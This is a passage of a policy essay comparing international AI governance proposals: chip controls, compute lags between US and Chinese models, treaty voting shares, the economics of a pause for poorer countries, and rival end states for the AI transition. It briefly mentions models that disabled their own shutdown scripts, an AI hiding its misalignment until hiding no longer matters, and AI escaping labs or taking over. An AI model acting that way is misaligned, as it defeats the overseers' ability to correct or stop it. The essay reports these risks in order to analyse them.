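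However, I would not rely on slow adoption for protection if the danger is an AI that acts on its own. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures before AI can cure anyone there, but a model that escapes from a laboratory can start hacking before anyone adopts it. An intelligence explosion would also require only a few AI companies to change how they work, and those companies adopt AI faster than anyone else and have the most to gain from doing so.

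Kapoor and colleagues answer the second point by describing a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If good research depends on judgement that is hard to score, AI may get very good at coding long before it can replace researchers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise because such results can go out of date in months. For now, this is some of the most relevant evidence against a sudden explosion, but we can infer little from it about whether one could happen in two years' time.

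### Would the leader have a decisive lead?

Anglophone authors often describe the advantage in military terms. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence could overpower the others as easily as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. They call the extreme case, in which one state can upset even the nuclear balance, a "strategic monopoly". In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares true superintelligence to having nuclear weapons before anyone else.

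One way to test this is to see how long leads last now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes a model's score on a common index and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. When China's Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, simply because time had passed without a better open model. Other estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, from Mozilla and from a forum analysis called *How far behind are open models?*, are longer:

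| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

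The last row gives reason to doubt the others because it uses a private benchmark. Developers can't see the questions, so they can't train for them, deliberately or by accident. Three months therefore probably understates how far behind the followers are. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

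Even so, a lead of three to ten months doesn't look decisive today. It also leaves little time for safety work, which is why some people want a lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead to allow time for managing risks, but a three-month lead provides only about three months, minus whatever time the leader needs to stay ahead.

A short lead could matter much more if progress sped up. With steady doubling, the ratio between leader and follower is

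*ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and doubling time of 5.5 months give 2^0.8, so the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Keep the same lag and shorten the doubling time, and the ratio grows quickly:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a lag of 4.4 months |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
| Half a month | About 450 times |

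This is why the AI Futures Project can say both that the winner of the race won't have much of a lead and that a tiny group would control the only superintelligences "for some months". If AI were improving itself, those months could be enough. The short lag in late 2026 therefore doesn't refute Plan A, which anticipated it. It is a bigger problem for anyone counting on a comfortable US lead.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same, and nobody knows whether it would. Followers would also be automating their research, which might keep them close. But if the leader kept its best model secret, they would have nothing to copy, and the lag could grow. Having a model that can complete longer tasks is also far from having a military advantage. Turning discoveries into weapons takes factories, tests and people willing to use the weapons, although a cyberattack needs much less.

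Goujon and Reynolds call the question of a decisive lead fundamental but don't claim to have answered it. They describe AI's role in building new AI as a spectrum, since laboratories have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. They think models can't yet build their successors without human involvement, but may be able to soon. Progress along this spectrum could still speed up sharply at some point, so their description doesn't rule out a threshold.

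In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. That is hard to reconcile with a single winner, unless one actor suddenly pulls ahead. The Centre for Future Generations handles the uncertainty better than most, with scenarios that leave open both whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several do. A plan built this way would have to work in more than one of the resulting worlds, which is much harder than working only in the expected one.

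### Does control of chips give control of AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which governments tracked and restricted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. Plan A goes further and makes joint control of chips the basis of its treaty.

Much of this premise would survive counting by tradition. Chinese planners want "extraordinary measures" to develop their own chips, BRICS leaders ask for access to critical components, and Japan plans to invest heavily in semiconductors. These governments all consider chips important and object to someone else controlling them. Several Chinese participants in Shanghai also told Graylin that American restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories with few chips test less thoroughly. They may be partly right, but a laboratory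 given more chips could just as easily use them for a bigger model.

The technical challenge comes from what Chinese engineers have done with weaker hardware. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones, and one called them "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei compensates with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave more like one large computer. This helps with training but does less to lower the cost of answering users' questions. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, so a fully Chinese route to a strong model exists.

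But most of China's best models didn't take that route. Graylin says frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or chips like it, which Chinese firms use through partners abroad. The short lag of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter, because leaky export controls may explain much of it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed one leak by banning the rental of American compute to Chinese developers through foreign data centres. The next year or two should show how much of China's progress depended on those rentals.

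Goujon and Reynolds estimate how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese firms under two American policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

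Strict controls would make a big difference in 2027. By 2030, the gap under strict controls could be 5 times instead of 17 if China's chip factories succeed, the same as under the looser policy with slow Chinese production. American officials can influence whether the factories succeed, mainly by restricting chip-making equipment, but they can't determine it.

A compute gap also doesn't produce a proportionate gap between models. In May, DeepSeek's founder thought China's shortage of compute put it about two years behind, which now looks too pessimistic for the best published models. The shortage probably matters more for how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users it can serve. It would matter most if AI systems started doing the research, because the country with more chips could run more copies of its best system. So chips could become more important just as the race got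 dangerous, which is a point in favour of the Anglophone plans.

Using chips as a weapon invites retaliation, however. In its August report, Rhodium Group describes China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, without which the US and its allies would struggle to build robots and other devices that run AI. American chips also depend on suppliers in Asia and Europe. Because control of the supply chain is spread over many countries, the chain is a better basis for a joint agreement than for one country's dominance.

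A joint agreement also has difficulties. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A needs governments to declare about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many of the systems for checking this don't exist yet. He adds that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but can't give either state a reason to stay in the deal when the balance of power changes. Under Plan A, the reason to stay is that a renewed race would be worse for both. No one knows whether a future leader would believe this when a rival's chips were about to fall behind.

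The comparison with uranium fails in two ways. Inspectors can't recall a published model by counting chips, because the model is a file, although running it at a large scale still takes many chips. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for an AI of a given ability, while the amount of uranium in a bomb doesn't shrink every year. For this reason, even Alexander doesn't expect an agreement based on tracking chips to work indefinitely. Controlling chips can give governments more time to reach a treaty, provided they sign it while dangerous training still needs a building they can find.

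## Would the premises about who decides and how the transition ends survive?

Even a treaty that could track every chip would have to settle who joins, what it is for and how it ends. Anglophone plans mostly assume that one or two great powers can set the terms, and that the main danger is AI that escapes control or that someone misuses. They also assume that slowing down is the cautious choice, and that the transition ends in a handover to aligned AI or in lasting restraint. All four premises would lose support if each tradition counted equally. One or two great powers could set the terms of an emergency halt, but not of much else. The premise about the main danger is right about the worst outcome. Whether slowing down is the cautious choice depends on what poorer countries get in return. The premise about how the transition ends is the weakest, although the rival end states depend on the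 same unsolved problem.

### Can one or two great powers settle the terms?

Plan A starts with a deal between the US and China. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues give those two countries the first seats on an Executive Council, which might later include other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

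The bluntest version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In this proposal the US and eight allies build AGI together, on the model of Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes follow equity, though companies that buy shares get none:

| Shareholder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
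| Eight other founding members, together | 15% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |
| All countries "in good standing", meaning that they have stopped training frontier models | 10% |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major questions, such as what values to give the AI, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass major decisions without anyone else.

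Half of the last 10% goes to countries in equal shares, and the other half in proportion to population. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would get about 1% and Malawi about 0.04%. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but sees it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

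Chinese official writing starts from equal sovereignty and a central role for the UN. In July, Huan Yu Ping (2026), a byline in People's Daily, called for governments to give up zero-sum thinking and build a fair and inclusive system together. Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping said the same month that "international consensus" should guide AI. Whatever Beijing's motives, there is a strong moral argument for this position, because an AI disaster would kill people in Malawi too, and they would have had almost no say in whether to take the risk.

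The usual reply is that only a few states can build or stop frontier systems, and that large bodies act slowly. Yang and colleagues, the Fudan team, make the second point themselves, writing that governments can haggle for years over a convention on one kind of algorithm while the technology moves on by several generations. Beijing also deals directly with Washington when that suits it. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with Brookings since 2019, and describes China and the US as the two major AI powers.

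But a deal between two powers wouldn't last long on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. The two powers would therefore need every other country to join fairly soon, and the draft agreement allows for sanctions against countries that refuse.

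*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle-sized powers could be the next to build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computers and called their researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China. But some of them left home long ago and may not want to return, and Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Such a coalition is unlikely to lead the field, but it could undermine a pause, which gives its members something to bargain with.

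Small groups aren't always quick, either, because two governments that each have a veto can get stuck as badly as the Security Council does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the deal has no decision procedures. The two governments can see each other's computers, but no rule settles what happens when they disagree. Plan A's answer, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, is that "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

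Kokotajlo models the deal on the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union. He said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact. The wartime alliance did work fast, but it also settled Poland's borders at Yalta with no Polish government present, and smaller countries are likely to remember that.

The premise about who decides survives for an emergency halt, which depends on the governments that control most of the chips and can't wait for 190 countries to vote. It fails for questions that will take years to settle, such as who shares the income and when the halt ends, because there would be time to ask every country. Forethought's treaty expires five years after AGI, or in 2045 at the latest. By then the founding countries could have had AGI for five years, and the other countries would be negotiating from a very weak position,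 so they would do better to get their votes at the start.

### Is loss of control the main danger?

Scher and colleagues rank an AI takeover first among the dangers because it would be permanent. They also list war, economic upheaval, misuse and police states, but write that "humanity can probably survive them".

Many governments would rank being excluded from AI at least as high. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's forum that the fear of missing out on an AI economy matters most to leaders of countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world.

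A different challenge comes from the essay on human control that Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, published in July 2026. The essay, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), appeared under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen asks whether people will stop using their own judgement as AI predictions improve. For Wen, the "deeper danger" is a society in which AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions.

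Wen blames a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency. Wen counters with Marx, who thought machines should extend human powers, and Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person shouldn't be good for only one purpose. On this view, an AI that always obeyed could still do great harm by making people worse at thinking. In *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks for us"), a column in the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (2026) compares letting AI think for us to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds you but doesn't build any muscle of your own.

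Plan A predicts that the Party will change its position once it understands what is at stake. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics that replaces an account of national interests. The Qiushi essay supports Friedman, since Wen has clearly thought about AI and is worried about something else. But in Shanghai the same week, Xi warned of loss of control, so there may have been some awakening too.

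The best argument for the Anglophone ranking is that extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from exclusion and students can learn to think again. This makes extinction the worst outcome, but it doesn't show which outcome is most likely, and exclusion is already happening.

The two lists of dangers also overlap. Officials who have lost the habit of checking an AI's advice won't notice when it misleads them on purpose, and a country whose hospitals all run on one foreign system can't easily switch it off. Some English-language writers call this concern "gradual disempowerment", and Plan A treats concentration of power as a central danger. The premise as summarized is therefore narrower than the version in the best Anglophone plans.

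Wen's essay argues that AI should remain a tool for ever because it is in essence human labour in material form. That conclusion doesn't follow, since the models that disabled their own shutdown scripts were also products of human labour.

When remedies conflict, preventing loss of control should probably come first because loss of control is the hardest to undo. The conflict is clearest over open-weight models. Plan A advises against releasing frontier weights because a hidden project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. It forecasts that, without the deal, superintelligence would come only two months after AI that outperforms the top human experts. But for a country worried about dependence, a model on its own computers is the best protection available.

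Plan A does offer a substitute, which its critics tend to overlook. Under "total research transparency", companies publish how they train their models, and the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up as a result. This would help Japan or India much more than Malawi, which would still have to rent its AI.

### Is slowing down the cautious choice?

Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and Plan A's economy grows enormously. But he and his colleagues still treat delay as the safe option, even though it means more deaths and less income in a country with too few doctors.

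Suppose a country of 20 million people has an average income of $2,000, and its economy would grow by 4% a year without AI and by 6% with AI that kept improving. Over ten years, the difference in income would add up to about $3,000 a person, or $60 billion for the country.

People could still use existing AI during a pause in training, however. If three-quarters of the extra growth came from AI that already existed, the economy would grow by 5.5% a year during the pause, and the loss would fall to about $780 a person. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still, over about 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. If he's right, poorer countries would gain more from help in using today's AI than from faster progress in frontier AI.

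Compensation would also be cheap. In the example, it comes to $78 a person each year, while Plan A's dividend for Americans starts at $25,000.

The same rough comparison works for lives. If a ten-year pause lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save 200,000 of the country's 20 million people on average. To outweigh that, the delayed AI would have had to save 20,000 people a year. About 140,000 people die in the country each year (seven per thousand), so AI would have to prevent one death in seven, starting at once, which seems unlikely. But if the pause lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, AI would need to prevent one death in seventy, and the pause could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented.

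The result therefore depends on a risk estimate that comes mostly from abroad. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but Malawi's government has no way of checking this. It would need its own experts in the discussions before it could reasonably agree.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked who would set the ceiling on AI capabilities, and what would stop them from creating artificial scarcity for profit. Another, who doubts that progress will be explosive, promised to support an agreement if AI pushed annual growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a much worse security threat than any so far. A conditional pause like this would appeal to poorer countries because they would give up nothing if AI turned out to be ordinary. But growth statistics might not move until an intelligence explosion had already begun,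 so the trigger would have to be a more direct measure of the danger, such as how much AI research AI systems do by themselves.

### What a pause would have to offer

The two most complete Anglophone plans already promise poorer countries something:

| What a poorer country would want | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing AI | Access for customers everywhere | Continued use of today's safe systems |
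| Its own models | Published research, but no open frontier weights | Small models freely, larger ones with permission |
| Income | Data centres and a share of AI wealth | Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| A say in the rules | Observer status | A possible council seat for states with power or leverage |

Under the draft agreement, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ is illegal. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. If Brazil wanted to train a Portuguese model using half the upper limit, it would need permission from a coalition led by Washington and Beijing. A fairer version would automatically approve models for languages, medicine and farming if they passed a safety test.

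The promises must also be hard to withdraw. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, lists coercion as one problem with sharing AI's benefits, because whoever shares them can threaten to stop. It recommends starting low-risk forms of sharing at once and including low- and middle-income countries in decisions. Money paid in advance or a vote on ending the pause would be more reliable than access to someone else's model.

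Even a generous deal could leave countries far apart. Scott Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten that if the US grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. By the same arithmetic, a poorer country that grew by 50% a year while the US doubled annually would become 58 times richer over the same period, but its economy would shrink about 18-fold relative to America's. Its people might be delighted to be so much richer, but its government would worry about the gap, because a country that far behind can't defend its share.

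Slowing down is cautious for the world as a whole if the risk is close to what Anglophone authors think. For poorer countries, it is cautious only if they get access to existing AI, reliable compensation, and a vote on when the pause ends. No current plan offers all three.

### Five ways to end the transition

Plan A ends in a handover. MIRI's agreement is often described as permanent restraint, but Scher and colleagues want to stop only until superintelligence is safe, which could take decades. The Chinese and Japanese proposals end differently:

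| End state | Who has the final say | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Handover (Plan A) | Aligned AI over the most dangerous powers, people over daily policy | Researchers correctly judge that the AI is aligned |
| Long restraint (MIRI) | People | The halt holds for as long as alignment takes |
| "Always under human control" (Chinese officials) | People, which in practice means governments | Control keeps up with capability |
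| Renegotiable contract (Yang's team) | People and AI together, by rules that conflict | A superintelligence keeps its word |
| Coexistence without control (Yamakawa) | AI, eventually | A superintelligence wants people around |

The Chinese official position sounds like the most conservative of the five, though it isn't hostile to AI. Xi asked how to get along with "thinking machines", and Rebecca Arcesati sees in his Shanghai speech a vision of people working alongside machine intelligence. But if capabilities keep growing and methods of control don't improve, the only way to keep AI *always* under human control is to stop making it more capable. Chinese officials haven't drawn this conclusion in public. If they did, their position would be very close to MIRI's, and American negotiators would have good reason to ask them about it.

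Yang and colleagues think who controls whom is the wrong question. They value a contract because the parties can change it, and their "Ethicist AI" is meant to stop either people or a superintelligence from declaring the discussion over. But the contract, like Yamakawa's coexistence, would last only as long as a superintelligence wanted it to.

Both proposals therefore need what alignment researchers are trying to produce, because an AI that keeps its promises to much weaker people is aligned in the way that matters most.

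A handover has one advantage over permanent human control. Alexander argues that once AI is aligned, the remaining dangers come from people, who might launch a nuclear war or abandon the treaty. Anyone who favors permanent human control has to explain what happens when a bad person is in charge. But Alexander also expects each country with AI to give its systems its own values, or to let companies choose them, and expects the systems to then bargain over any conflicts. Countries without their own AI would presumably have nobody to bargain for them, so the exclusion in the first premise would continue after the handover.

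The handover fails as a shared assumption. No government has endorsed it, the Vatican's teaching probably rules it out, and MIRI would postpone the question. The order of steps can still win wide agreement, because Plan A keeps people in charge until about 2040 and the other end states could begin the same way. Human control with a ceiling on capabilities leaves every later choice open. A handover or an AI-led government could be irreversible, so the burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to start with either.

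### What the Anglophone plans see

The test also works in the other direction, and the largest omission it reveals is AI abuse by one's own government. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) describes how Iran built a system of digital censorship and surveillance over 15 years with technology from Chinese companies. The authorities then used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests, killing at least 7,000 people.

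Iran belongs to BRICS, whose statement on AGI raises concerns about dependence and a few powerful actors. Wen Ping's essay calls for legal limits and ethics reviews, but it places duties on companies and developers. Yang's team blames technology giants. There are exceptions, such as Abungu and his co-authors' warning about lasting dictatorship, but few are official.

Several Anglophone authors have the same worry about their own side. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to win a domestic power struggle but could use superintelligence, and he sees "a very real chance" that the US would stop being a democracy. To protect against an American takeover of the project, Forethought's proposal puts half the data centres outside the US, gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and splits the encrypted model so that two-thirds of the founders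 must agree to unlock it.

They haven't solved the problem, because enforcement creates powers that governments can abuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does. One of Alexander's readers imagined immigration agents with a bigger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centres, and doubted that the agents would try hard to avoid mistakes.

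Equal weighting would make abuse by governments look like a minor danger, since most official texts from outside the West leave it out. This is a serious flaw in the method, because governments have an obvious reason not to write about such abuse, and their documents are poor evidence of what the people they rule fear.

The second omission is verification. Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, spies and whistleblowers, and checking for banned research by interviewing researchers. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre. The main Chinese, BRICS and Indian texts contain nothing comparable, though Weibing Wang's plan and the World Internet Conference report both include inspectors. The gap follows from the principle of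 equal sovereignty. A government that treats outside criticism as interference will find it hard to invite foreigners into its laboratories, so its safety promises will be difficult to check.

Few of the other proposals include a plan for what to do if alignment fails. Kokotajlo's main fear is that a clever AI will realise it is misaligned and hide this until hiding it no longer matters. Ordinary trial and error wouldn't catch such a failure. In Plan A, researchers would deliberately build some misaligned systems under tight security to learn how they behave. They would expect to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence.

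If a system did escape, they would be ready to trade with it, not just treat it as an enemy. Yamakawa plans for the same situation and would recognise the idea. Trading might work with an AI of roughly human ability, which could want computing time or a promise that it won't be deleted, but a superintelligence could probably secure both without a trade.
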